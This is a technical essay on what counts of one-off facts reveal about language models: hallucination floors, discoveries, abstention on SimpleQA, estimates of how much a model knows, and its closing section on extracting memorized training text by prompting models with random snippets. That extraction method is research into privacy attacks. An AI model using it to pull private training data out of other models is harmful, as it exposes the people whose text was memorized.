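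A developer with access to the training text can measure the innovation rate directly by checking which outputs the text contains. Das and Srivastava did this for small n-gram models trained on 2,350 customer reviews, and found that the rate closely tracked how often human and machine judges classed an output as not a review. Not being a review is a crude substitute for being false, and exact matching suits short reviews better than long answers, whose wording is almost always new.

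### When some unseen statements are more plausible

All of these results rely on the assumption that a model can't tell unseen truths from unseen falsehoods. Taken literally, this would mean that a model could discover a new truth only by extraordinary luck. Yet Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that recent models have contributed to new results in mathematics, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

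They therefore drop the assumption for a set of promising candidates, called the *frontier*. Each candidate on the frontier has a probability between α and β of being true, given the training text. The remaining unseen statements are still indistinguishable, and almost all are false. The expected ratio of discoveries to falsehoods on the frontier lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If every candidate has an even chance of being true, the model produces one falsehood for each discovery on average.

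The singleton rate then limits discoveries as well as errors. If the model's calibration doesn't mix frontier statements with facts from the training text, the expected probability of a discovery is at most

β × (singleton rate + miscalibration + √(3 ln(3/g)/n)),

with probability at least 1 − g. A training text with no singletons leaves a calibrated model little room to say anything new, true or false. Uzunoglu and colleagues also report that models trained on data with more singletons made more discoveries in materials science and genomics.

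The floor on errors can therefore be well below the singleton rate if there is a sound basis for giving some unseen statements more probability than others. Suppose a model gives 20% of its probability to unseen statements, half of it to frontier candidates with an even chance of being true and half to false statements. On average, 5% of its statements would be discoveries and 15% would be falsehoods. Strangers' birthdays have no such frontier, so nearly all of the 20% would be false.

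## Do models err as often as the count of one-off facts predicts?

A direct test of the floor would measure the singleton rate of one type of arbitrary fact, such as birthdays, in the text used to train a real base model, and compare it with how often the model gets such facts wrong. None of the studies described here did this. Kalai and colleagues' figure of 20% of birthday facts appearing exactly once is hypothetical. The empirical support they cite comes from experiments with small training sets, in which the researchers chose how often each fact appeared.

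Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns describe those experiments in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. (The journal prints its reviewers' initials and employers, which match those of Kalai and Vempala.) Miao and Kearns began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each fact came from IMDb, an online film database, and listed six items: actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They gave each fact a random number of copies, then drew 10,000 training statements from the pool of copies, putting each one back after drawing it. The numbers of copies followed a *Pareto distribution*, in which a few facts have many copies and most have few. They could vary the singleton rate from 0% to 100% by changing how unequal the distribution was. Each model then generated 10,000 statements, and Miao and Kearns counted any that were missing from the full list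 of true facts as hallucinations.

The hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line with the singleton rate, from about 0% when no training statements were singletons to about 50% when all of them were. The models therefore erred about half as often as the singleton rate alone would suggest. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate, because miscalibration rose too. At a singleton rate of 100%, a model that errs 50% of the time must be miscalibrated by nearly 50 percentage points, since the theorem's other error terms are small.

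The likely reason is copying. If a name occurs in only one film, a bigram model has only one way to continue after it, so it tends to reproduce that film's entry. The model therefore gives the training facts far more probability than they have in the whole population of facts. How much a model copies depends on its design. Miao and Kearns found that the relationship between the three quantities varied considerably with the type of model, its capacity and the data. The singleton rate predicted whether errors would rise or fall, but not how many there would be.

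Miao and Kearns also tried bell-shaped and Poisson distributions for the numbers of copies. These kept the singleton rate between about 70% and 90%, too narrow a range to reveal much of a trend. In an early version of the study, they also used *in-context learning*, which means putting examples in a model's prompt instead of training on them. They gave Google's Gemini model over 1,000 statements about invented people and places, then checked its new statements against the full invented list. Errors rose with the singleton rate under the Pareto distribution but showed no relationship with it under the bell-shaped one.

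The final version replaces this with *fine-tuning*, which means further training an existing model on new text. Miao and Kearns fine-tuned two small models, T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies. Both are transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. The models again made fewer errors when the singleton rate was lower.

### Missing facts or too little memory?

In the film experiments, a lower singleton rate also meant fewer distinct facts. With 10,000 training statements and a singleton rate of 100%, a model has to learn 10,000 facts, but if a few facts fill most of the training set, it has far fewer to learn. Errors could therefore rise with the singleton rate partly because the model's memory is limited.

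Limited memory can cause errors even when no fact is missing. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) derives that when a model can't store the facts exactly, the best use of its memory gives some non-facts the same high confidence as facts. Small transformers trained on random strings behaved similarly, including one with only 15,145 adjustable numbers (a modern chatbot has billions). An error rate above the floor is therefore not evidence that the singleton rate underestimates the missing mass.

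Testing the floor on a real model also requires an estimate of its miscalibration, and nobody knows the true frequencies of facts in the world's text. Miao and Kearns therefore propose a version that uses the training text in their place:

hallucination rate ≥ f1/n − √(D/2) − error terms.

Here D is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. To calculate it, one groups statements by the probability the model gives them, then compares each group's share of the training text with its share of the model's output.

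This version can't be right. A model that recites its training text, producing each statement with the same frequency as in the text, has the same distribution as the text, so D is zero and the formula predicts errors at about the singleton rate. But if the training text is true, the model never errs. The proof goes wrong because it treats the groups as fixed in advance, although they depend on the training text through the model. Comparing the model with fresh text would avoid the problem. The experimental results are unaffected because Miao and Kearns calculated miscalibration from the true frequencies, which they knew for their artificial populations.

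### Fewer errors from repeated examples

If miscalibration lowers the floor, a developer might reduce errors by making a model miscalibrated on purpose. Miao and Kearns did this by repeating some of the training examples. A small invented case shows why it can work. Suppose the training text has two films, A and B, once each. They share a director but have no other item in common, and each accounts for half of the world's film statements. A bigram model that reaches the director's name can't tell which film it started with, so it picks the genre and year of either film with equal probability. Half of its statements mix the two films. Now suppose that film A appears twice in the training text:

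| Statement | True share | Model's share before | Model's share after repeating A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film A, correct | 50% | 25% | 44% |
| Film B, correct | 50% | 25% | 11% |
| Mixtures of the two | 0% | 50% | 44% |

Repeating film A reduces the errors from 50% to 44%. Before the repetition, the model is perfectly calibrated by Kalai and Vempala's definition, because it gives each of the four possible statements a probability of 25%, equal to their average true share. Afterwards it is miscalibrated by 44 percentage points. Repeating film B as well would restore the original probabilities and return the errors to 50%.

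Miao and Kearns saw the same pattern on a larger scale. In the early version of their study, which used 5,000 training statements, repeating the first 312 raised miscalibration sharply and lowered the hallucination rate. The hallucination rate fell most, by up to 50%, when the singleton rate was high. As they repeated more of the statements, both miscalibration and the hallucination rate moved back toward their starting values, because doubling every count leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

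In the fine-tuned models, repeating 5% of the examples cut hallucination by up to 40%, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight configurations tested. Repeating examples late in training, however, increased GPT-2's errors. Accuracy at completing biographies stayed about the same, so the models had not learned more facts but more often generated the ones they already knew.

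The added copies don't change the missing mass either. They are not new draws from the world's text, so the singleton rate has to be counted before they are added. Otherwise, a developer could repeat every example once, reduce the singleton rate to zero, and wrongly conclude that the training text had no gaps.

Developers usually remove duplicates from training text to limit memorization and help models generalize. Miao and Kearns argue that their results challenge doing this in every case. The results support repeating selected true statements, which is different from keeping whatever duplicates the web contains. All the training statements in the experiments were true, whereas a popular rumour on the web may have more copies than its correction.

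The loss of calibration is also a drawback. After the repetition, the model's probabilities reflect less accurately how common its statements are in the world, so they are less useful to a developer deciding when the model should abstain.

### Discoveries from the same missing mass

The singleton rate limits a model's discoveries as well as its errors, according to the upper limit that Uzunoglu and colleagues derived for a frontier of candidates, each with a probability between α and β of being true. They also prove a lower limit. With probability at least 1 − g,

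expected probability of a discovery ≥ α(1 − ρ) × (singleton rate − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/g − √(6 ln(6/g)/n)).

The new quantity, ρ, is the share of a model's unseen statements that lie outside the frontier, where almost everything is false. Suppose the singleton rate is 20%, α is 0.2, β is 0.5 and ρ is 0.5. For a calibrated model trained on plenty of text, discoveries would make up between 2% and 10% of its statements. If ρ were 1 instead, the lower limit would be zero. The result doesn't show that a model will find the frontier, since ρ already measures how well it does so.

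To test whether more singletons lead to more discoveries, Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned two models with publicly available weights, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it. In the materials task, a model had to give an exact formula when given a set of chemical elements, some desired properties, and a crystal structure with the identities of the atoms removed. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of the Materials Project, a database of materials, and the test used formulas that first appeared in a September 2025 copy. Both models' original training data ended before either date.

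The genomics task gave the model a 200-letter stretch of DNA and asked it to find the single edit that produced a given change in the DNA's regulatory activity in three types of human cell. For both tasks, Uzunoglu and colleagues built training sets with singleton rates from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. They first trained the models to answer directly, using 10,000 examples for materials or 20,000 for genomics. They then trained them on 4,000 examples with reasoning written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.

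They scored the models in two ways. Under *pass@1*, a model gives one answer, generated without randomness. Under *pass@16*, it gives 16 randomly generated answers and succeeds if any of them is right. Discoveries increased with the singleton rate in both tasks, for both models, after both stages and under both scores. For gpt-oss-20b on materials, the pass@16 results after the second stage were:

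| Singleton rate | Found, with the crystal structure | Found, without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.3% | 13.9% |
| 50% | 22.5% | 15.3% |
| 100% | 27.8% | 20.6% |

Removing the crystal structure made the task harder, but the gain stayed between six and seven points. Most of the gain came in the upper half of the range. The trend also held when the model did more or less reasoning before answering.

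The singletons in these experiments differ from one-off statements. In materials, a singleton is a *chemical system*, the set of elements in a material, that appears in only one training example. Water (H₂O) and hydrogen peroxide (H₂O₂) belong to the same system, so if a training set has one example of each, their system is not a singleton, although each formula appears once. In genomics, a singleton is a DNA sequence that shares no more than 150 letters with any other in the training set. Uzunoglu and colleagues also set the singleton rate by selecting examples, so the rate no longer estimates the chance that another example drawn from the database would be new.

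The results on the later materials don't fit the missing-mass explanation well. At every singleton rate, 98% to 99% of the model's answers in that test were formulas absent from its training set. That share had little room to grow, but a higher singleton rate made more of the novel answers correct, so errors fell as discoveries rose. When the researchers tested the model on unused materials from the 2024 copy, novel answers became more common as the singleton rate rose, and both discoveries and errors increased. They attribute the difference to a change in the kinds of materials being added to the database, because the theorems apply only to the distribution that produced the training data.

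Training on more varied examples might also explain the gain. Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this with training sets that all had 10,000 examples from the same 5,000 chemical systems, but with singleton rates from 0% to 40%. Discoveries still increased with the singleton rate, so the number of different systems can't be the whole explanation. But with both totals fixed, raising the singleton rate also puts more examples in each of the remaining systems. At 0%, every system has two examples, while at 40%, 4,000 systems have one each and the other 1,000 have six each. The gain could come from the singletons or from these larger groups.

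The effect disappeared when gpt-oss-20b went through the second-stage materials data three or five times instead of once. Extra passes increased discoveries at low singleton rates and reduced them at high ones, so discoveries were roughly flat across the range. With extra passes, calibration error rose with the singleton rate, as the theory would predict if the model was putting more of its probability on memorized examples. However, this was a conventional measure of calibration error, which compares how often an answer recurs among the 16 with how often it is correct, and not the quantity in the theorem.

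### When discoveries become training data

A developer may also want to train a model on its past discoveries so that it keeps making new ones. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, analyse a loop in which a model generates candidates, a checker accepts or rejects them, and the accepted candidates become training data for the next round. Applied to one batch of outputs, the Good-Turing estimate gives the chance that the next output will differ from those in the batch. They point out that this doesn't show how many discoveries remain, because a different output may be false or may repeat a discovery from an earlier round.

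Later discoveries also take more attempts. Suppose the probability of finding the jth most accessible truth is proportional to 1/jᵃ, where a is greater than 1. If the model keeps generating true statements at a reasonable rate and the checker keeps accepting them, the number of attempts needed for D discoveries grows as Dᵃ. For a = 2, ten times as many discoveries take a hundred times as many attempts.

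The checker's mistakes matter more as new truths become rarer. Suppose half of all candidates are false, and the checker accepts every true candidate and 1% of the false ones. If 5% of candidates are new truths, about 9% of the new material it accepts is false. If only 0.1% are new truths, about 83% is false. Avestimehr and colleagues show that retraining can make this worse, because a false statement accepted once may become more likely in later rounds.

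### Why assistants depart from the floor

Post-training can teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know an answer, which breaks the calibration that the floor depends on. Kalai and colleagues write that assistants "should be poorly calibrated" because they should not hallucinate. They derive this claim from their theorem rather than from comparing models before and after post-training.

The effect of abstention is clear on SimpleQA, a test with 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on it, first with the questions alone and then with an instruction to make a best guess because only correct answers would earn credit.

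| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

With the questions alone, o4-mini has the higher accuracy, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. Telling GPT-5-mini to guess raises its error rate from 20.8% to 76.7% and puts it ahead of o4-mini on accuracy. Guessing gains it 5.8 points of right answers at the cost of 55.9 points of wrong ones. Since the instruction can't change what was in the training text, no singleton rate could predict both of GPT-5-mini's error rates. (OpenAI's own earlier figures, which Kalai and colleagues reported in 2025, are a little different but show the same contrast, with error rates of 26% and 75%.)

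A second experiment shows how scoring can discourage developers from reducing errors. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues had four leading models of the time answer each SimpleQA question twice. The same model then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. Kalai and colleagues report the accuracy and the score with one point deducted for each wrong answer, and the difference between the two gives the error rate:

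| Model | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removes between a third and two-thirds of the errors, but it also lowers every model's accuracy, so a developer who chose by accuracy would reject it in all four cases. With the one-point deduction, the check improves every score, and GPT-5's rises from 0.05 to 0.28.

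Kalai and colleagues then stated the scoring rule in each question. The version with the check now scored higher for all four models at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers used a different procedure there. Abstaining would have been pointless without a penalty, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead of checking whether they agreed.

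Stating the rule usually made the models abstain more as the penalty grew, but not enough. When the penalty for a wrong answer was three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question.

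## How much does a model know that it has not said?

Li and colleagues counted the theorems that language models named and used the counts to estimate how many more the models could name. They call the method KnowSum. An ordinary exam can reveal only the knowledge that its writers thought to ask about, so KnowSum repeats one open request thousands of times.

For mathematical theorems, they asked each model 30,000 times for a list of 20 names, with a prompt that encouraged variety and rare theorems. A program looked up each name in Wikipedia, MathSciNet (a database of mathematical publications) and ProofWiki, and discarded any name it couldn't find. Names that led to the same page counted as one theorem. For diseases, they requested 3,000 lists of 50 names and checked them against the Disease Ontology, a catalogue of 11,872 diseases. They then used Efron and Thisted's version of the smoothed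 Good-Toulmin estimator to predict how many new names would appear in a further sample 100 times as large. Adding the number of names already seen to this prediction gives the model's estimated total.

They tested nine models in use in 2024 and early 2025, which newer ones have since replaced:

| Model | Valid mathematical names | Theorems seen | Theorems, estimated total | Diseases seen | Diseases, estimated total |
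|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 536,000 | 702 | 1,189 | 589 | 1,096 |
| GPT-3.5 | 545,000 | 868 | 1,064 | 523 | 706 |
| Llama 3 70B | 488,000 | 1,432 | 1,706 | 1,777 | 7,564 |
| Llama 3 3B | 429,000 | 1,035 | 1,331 | 1,374 | 3,002 |
| Mistral-7B | 17,000 | 753 | 1,194 | 859 | 1,276 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95,000 | 444 | 1,162 | 763 | 763 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92,000 | 120 | 201 | 213 | 686 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 570,000 | 148 | 241 | 193 | 752 |
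| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 461,000 | 100 | 515 | 298 | 306 |

GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o has the higher estimated total. This can happen because repeated names are evidence that a model is running out of new ones. Suppose model A names 700 theorems, 100 of them once and 15 twice, while model B names 870, 120 of them once and 60 twice. Chao's formula gives at least 100²/(2 × 15), or about 333, unseen theorems for A and 120²/(2 × 60), or 120, for B. A's estimated total is therefore higher, at 1,033 to B's 990, although B has more theorems at every frequency. Li and colleagues report the same pattern in the real data, where GPT-3.5 had more theorems than GPT-4o at every frequency, but GPT-4o had a steeper drop from theorems named once to theorems named more often.

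They applied the method to two other tasks. In the first, models searched for or answered questions about 340 biomedical topics, and the kinds counted were the subject headings of the relevant papers. DeepSeek-V3's searches found the most headings, 2,260, but GPT-3.5 had the highest estimated total, 10,367. In the second, each model answered two open-ended prompts 1,000 times each. One prompt asked for a possible use of language models. Most models gave about 23% of the distinct answers they were estimated to have.

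### What happens at t = 100

Li and colleagues tested their method by taking a random half, third or quarter of the lists and predicting how many new theorems the remaining lists would contain. The predictions closely matched the true numbers, which is good evidence that the method works for t up to 3. But the totals in the table use t = 100, and even with n = 600,000 independent observations, the general guarantee fails once t approaches ln n, or about 13.

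The weights in the formula show what goes wrong. The formula ignores all counts above a cutoff k, which is 8 for most models, and the weights at t = 100 are then:

| Times seen, r | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | +7.7 | −26.4 | +52.4 | −65.2 | +52.0 | −25.9 | +7.4 | −0.9 |

As t grows without limit, these weights approach 8, −28, 56, −70, 56, −28, 8 and −1, so the estimate levels off for any data. Li and colleagues chose t = 100 because their totals changed little beyond about t = 80, but the plateau comes from fixing k and is not evidence that a model has run out of theorems. With k = 1 or k = 2, the same limit gives f1 or 2f1 − f2, the numbers of missing kinds estimated by the first- and second-order jackknife. KnowSum's total is thus close to an eighth-order jackknife, and it has the same difficulty with very rare kinds.

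Suppose a model could name 10,000 obscure theorems, each with a 1% chance of appearing in the experiment. About 100 of them would appear, nearly all only once. A further sample 100 times as large would add about 6,260 new theorems, but the formula predicts about 745.

The large weights also magnify chance differences. A theorem seen three times adds 52 to the estimate. If the model had mentioned it once more, the theorem would subtract 65 instead, a change of about 118. GPT-4o's estimated lead over GPT-3.5 is 125 theorems, so one more mention of each of two such theorems could reverse the ranking again.

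The choice of k can matter even more. Li and colleagues chose between 6, 8 and 10 for each model, and report that their totals were not very sensitive to it. With Corbet's butterfly counts, however, changing k from 6 to 8 to 10 gives predictions of about 260, 760 and 2,300 new species for t = 100, which would mean two more centuries of trapping. Testing on held-back data can identify the best k for t up to 3, but that k need not be the best for t = 100.

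Some of the published totals are impossible. Li and colleagues made a narrow and a broad count in each subject. The narrow count covered only items whose page title contains "theorem", or only diseases of particular parts of the body ("anatomical" diseases). The broad count also included laws, conjectures and similar items, or all diseases. A model can't have more unseen items in the narrow category than in the broad one that contains it, but four of the nine models do:

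| Model | Unseen items, narrow category | Unseen items, broad category |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, diseases | 1,234 | 417 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, diseases | 95 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, mathematics | 93 | 41 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, mathematics | 415 | 356 |

Mistral-7B's estimated total is 1,723 for anatomical diseases and 1,276 for all diseases. For this model k was 10, which gives a weight of −192 to items seen four times and +230 to items seen five times. One more mention of a disease seen four times would therefore raise the estimate by 422, nearly the whole difference between the two totals.

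The formula can also give a negative number of unseen items. *UCS* (2026), which uses a similar estimator to choose examples for prompts, replaces negative results with zero. Doing the same here would explain why the estimated total for Qwen2.5-7B is exactly the number of diseases it had already named.

In the biomedical question-answering task, the formula almost entirely determined the estimated share of subject headings already seen. Mistral-7B's answers yielded 630 headings and an estimated total of 6,596. With k = 10, the formula gives that total if every heading appeared exactly once (630 + 9.47 × 630 = 6,596). Such a sample has an estimated coverage of zero. For eight of the nine models, the published share of headings already seen matches, to the nearest percentage point, the share the formula gives when every heading appears once, which is 15%, 12% or 10% for k = 6, 8 or 10 respectively.

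### Unequal samples

Another problem is that Mistral-7B has only about 17,000 valid names, although every model should have produced 600,000 names. The first column of the results table gives the number of names that passed the check for each model, calculated from the counts and percentages that Li and colleagues report for its most common items.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's total is low for a different reason, apparently a smaller sample. Fermat's last theorem, the Pythagorean theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems each appear 4,994 times in its data, whereas DeepSeek-V3's most common theorem appears 29,999 times. This suggests that Claude's theorem data came from about 5,000 lists instead of 30,000, and the disease counts suggest about 1,090 lists instead of 3,000. A smaller sample reveals fewer rare names and makes the further sample at t = 100 smaller too, so Claude's observed counts and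 estimated totals are not comparable with those of the other models.

When a model is asked for names in lists, separate lists are independent even though the names within each are not. If a rare theorem appears at most once in any list, the number of lists that contain it still follows almost the distribution that the formula assumes, so the estimate's bias barely changes. Its random error can be larger, however, because related theorems may tend to appear in the same lists. Models also sometimes repeat a name within a list, as GPT-3.5 did when it named the Pythagorean theorem 32,631 times in 30,000 lists. A rare theorem that appears twice in one list no longer counts as a singleton.

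### One way of asking

Asking for a longer list without repeats also forces a model past its first few choices. Li and colleagues found that asking for 20 theorems at a time revealed more theorems than asking for ten, and that clearer instructions helped too. Both changes raised the estimated total as well as the number seen. This suggests that the estimate does not measure a fixed stock of knowledge, because the size of such a stock would not depend on how the request was worded.

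The method of drawing tokens also affects the totals. *Temperature* controls how strongly a model favours its most probable tokens. At 1, a program draws tokens with the probabilities the model gives them, while lower values make improbable tokens rarer. At zero, the model would give the same 20 theorems every time. Li and colleagues compared temperatures of 0.7 and 1, and also tried excluding the least probable tokens at each step. A temperature of 1 with no exclusions gave the highest totals, so they used those settings throughout.

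With that setting, though, almost any sequence of tokens has a nonzero probability. Given enough attempts, a model would name every theorem in the databases, including those absent from its training text, just as a program that typed random letters eventually would. In the strict sense of richness, all nine models can name the same number of theorems. They differ in how probable each name is, so a count is meaningful only with a stated sample size. For a model with 600,000 valid names, t = 100 would mean another 60 million.

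Even the required format of an answer can change the result. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) used 31 short prompts, nearly all of the form "Name a" followed by a category, and compared plain replies with replies in JSON, a format for passing data between programs. The answers in JSON were less varied.

In *Probing the Knowledge Boundary*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how the method of questioning affects the number of statements a model produces. They questioned Meta's Llama 3.1 405B about three areas of machine learning. One method kept asking for more points about the whole topic until new ones became scarce or 15 rounds had passed. Another divided the topic into subtopics, divided those again, and questioned the model about each. The second method produced about 20 times as many valid, distinct statements. A discovery curve for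 the first method would therefore have looked nearly flat when that method had obtained only about a twentieth of what the second did. Yang and colleagues define the total as a property of both the model and the questioning procedure.

### When two names mean one thing

All these counts depend on recognizing when two answers are the same. Suppose a model names only 100 theorems, each 100 times. None of them is rare, so the estimated number of unseen theorems is zero. Now suppose the merging step fails for one name in 200, each time because of a different unusual wording. The 10,000 names then include 50 false singletons. KnowSum counts these as 50 extra theorems and adds about 7.7 unseen theorems for each, which brings the total to about 533.

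Collecting more data makes this worse. With ten times as many names and the same error rate, there would be 500 false singletons and an estimated total of about 4,430, although the model still names only 100 theorems.

KnowSum avoids many of these errors by using web pages, because an unrecognized wording usually leads to the right page or to none. But for names found in MathSciNet, the program used the search phrase itself to identify the theorem, so two wordings of the same theorem could be counted as two theorems. KnowSum also makes the opposite error, counting Gödel's two incompleteness theorems as one because they share a page.

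*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, from October 2026, shows how much the rule for merging can matter. The paper looks for the best prompt for a task, and the kinds it counts are short instructions, called *units*, that might improve the prompt, such as "no filler words". For each of five benchmarks, a model proposed three batches of 60 units. A program then merged units that shared enough words, and Chao's formula gave an estimate of the total number of units.

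When two units were merged only if they shared at least half of their combined vocabulary, nearly every unit was a singleton, and the estimated chance that the next one would be new stayed near 100%. When the threshold was a quarter, the same proposals gave finite estimates of the number of units, from about 191 for one benchmark to about 550 for another. The paper concludes that whether the supply of units appears to run out depends on how finely one distinguishes them, not on the task.

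The estimates also varied with the model that proposed the units and the batches included. For HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require facts from several documents, the estimated total was 337 when a small model, Qwen3-8B, proposed the units and 1,061 when a stronger model did. Leaving out one of Qwen's three batches at a time gave totals from 159 to 498.

These numbers have little effect on the paper's estimate of how good a prompt could become. On five of the six benchmarks used for that estimate, the fitted curve predicts no improvement beyond the best prompt already found, which implies that the missing units would add nothing, however many there are. This may undervalue them, because units found only once improved results more than units found at least three times on four of the five benchmarks where the paper compared the two groups. On HotpotQA, the average gains were 2.7 percentage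 points for units found once and 0.4 for units found at least three times.

The paper's main question is whether one model can convey a concept to another in words. One model labels texts according to a written rule, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. A second model sees the labelled texts and tries to write down the rule, and the two rules are compared on new texts. Across 14 models and 1,270 concepts, the models conveyed 321 concepts as well as simple rules that a computer can check. For 884 concepts, results were still improving as models became more capable, and for 65 they levelled off below that standard. Concepts related to identity and social groups were overrepresented among these 65. The paper found studies of human agreement for 37 of the 65, and people agreed moderately or well on 76% of those, so the limit seems to come from the models tested rather than from language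 in general.

### Naming and knowing

Li and colleagues acknowledge that knowing a theorem's name is not the same as understanding it. Their check also accepted answers that don't name a theorem. Mistral-7B's third most common valid answer was "List of Theorems", the title of a web page, and "Theorem" passed as well. Together these two made up about 5% of its valid answers.

Failing to name a theorem shows even less about what a model knows. The count is 241 theorems for DeepSeek-V3, one of the strongest models of early 2025, and 1,331 for Llama 3 3B, a very small model. DeepSeek-V3 gave almost the same list every time. Its eight most common theorems each appeared about 27,000 to 30,000 times in 30,000 lists. These figures show a lot about how varied its lists are, but very little about whether it could state or prove a theorem it left out.

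*The One-Word Census* (2026) shows the difference between variety and knowledge more clearly. It asked 105 models to name one example from each of a set of categories. Microsoft's Phi-4 gave the most unusual answers, and 32% of its answers were unique to it. In a sample of 22 of these unique answers, 15 were valid, including the mineral pectolite, but most of the others were outside the category, such as "barometer" for weather. Another 27 models never gave a unique answer, but a model can know other answers even if it always gives the most common one.

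In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues test whether a model recalls too much or too little when asked to list everything it knows about a topic. In *KnowledgeBerg*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues use sets of known size, so they can measure coverage without estimating a total. Their benchmark has 4,800 multiple-choice questions that require knowing a whole set.

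A more ambitious approach uses a program that asks a model for facts about a starting subject, picks out the people, places and things mentioned, and asks about each of those in turn. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) examines GPTKB v1.5, a database that researchers built this way from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The database contains 100 million statements about six million subjects and cost over $10,000 to produce. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) has models write whole encyclopedias from memory and checks a sample of the claims. Such collections contain statements that anyone can check, whereas KnowSum only estimates the number of unseen theorems.

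Comparing models by the statements they produce still leaves the problem of the unseen. Yang and colleagues used their subtopic method to compare three sizes of Llama 3.1, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. When they pooled the statements from all three, the models had produced 27.3%, 36.9% and 39.0% of the pool, which they interpret as knowledge growing with size. But these shares add up to only 103%, so no more than about 3% of the statements came from more than one model. Three related models presumably share far more knowledge than that. Either each model stated only a small part of what it knew, or the step that merges duplicates failed to recognize the same fact in different words.

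Comparing a model's statements with an outside reference leads to a similar difficulty. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked 20 models for all the facts they knew about 10,000 subjects with Wikipedia articles. For each subject, they compiled a reference from the article and up to 20 web documents, then measured the share of the model's statements that the reference supported and the share of the reference that the model covered. Requiring a standard format made the statements more accurate but reduced coverage. The reference is also incomplete. In a test on 100 subjects, 20 documents contained only 55% of the information in 50 documents and 41% of that in 200. A true statement can therefore lack support because the sampled documents omit it.

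## How much of its training text has a model memorized?

Anyone who has a model's training text can check which parts of it the model repeats. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) call a passage *extractably memorized* if someone without access to the training text can find a prompt that makes the model reproduce it word for word. They required a match of at least 50 tokens. In news articles newer than the training sets, they had found no overlap of more than 25 tokens with older text, apart from direct quotations, and they doubled that length to be safe.

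A count of the passages found so far is only a lower bound, because the next prompt may bring out another one. In early work, researchers extracted only 600 passages from OpenAI's GPT-2, about 0.00001% of its training text, and confirmed them by searching the web by hand. But when given the 50 or so tokens that preceded a passage in the training text, many models completed about 1% of passages correctly. Nasr and colleagues found that most of this gap arose because models had been producing far more copied text than the slow manual searches had confirmed.

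### Copies in a billion tokens

Nasr and colleagues prompted nine open models with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia until each had produced a billion tokens, then looked for the output in a sorted index of training text. Copied passages made up between 0.16% and 1.4% of the output. The kinds they counted were distinct strings of 50 tokens. These are the results for four of the models, whose names give their size in billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model):

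| Model | Share of output copied | Distinct strings found | Estimated total, Good-Turing | Estimated total, Chao1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.453% | 811,000 | 4.4 million | 2.4 million |
| GPT-Neo 6B | 0.220% | 591,000 | 3.6 million | 2.3 million |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.548% | 1,281,000 | 6.8 million | 4.2 million |
| RedPajama 7B | 1.438% | 2,900,000 | 11.3 million | 5.9 million |

Pythia 1.4B is ahead of GPT-Neo 6B in every column, but it has memorized less. When Nasr and colleagues kept querying both models, new memorized strings from Pythia became scarce sooner, after 60 billion queries by their count, and GPT-Neo produced more in total.

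The early rate is misleading because it combines how often a model copies anything with how often a copy is new. GPT-Neo produced less than half as much copied text as Pythia but 73% as many distinct strings, because fewer of its copies were repeats. Only the second factor matters for the total, since a model that seldom copies only has to generate more output before its memorized text appears. When Nasr and colleagues plotted distinct strings against the number of copied strings rather than all output, GPT-Neo had more distinct strings than Pythia at every point.

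To estimate the total number of strings a model has memorized, the researchers first considered *mark-and-recapture*, which ecologists use to count fish. If someone marks N fish and later catches K, of which L have marks, the estimate is NK/L. This assumes all fish are equally easy to catch. A model produces some memorized strings far more often than others, so the method greatly underestimates the total.

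The plain Good-Turing estimate gives only the chance that the next copied string will be new, so Nasr and colleagues applied it repeatedly, a method called *sequential Good-Turing*. A program uses Gale and Sampson's smoothed estimates to simulate the next string, which is either new or a repeat. It adds the string to the table of counts, recalculates the estimates and draws again. Without the smoothing, the average result would be roughly that of Good and Toulmin's series, so there is little reason to expect the method to predict much further ahead than the series does.

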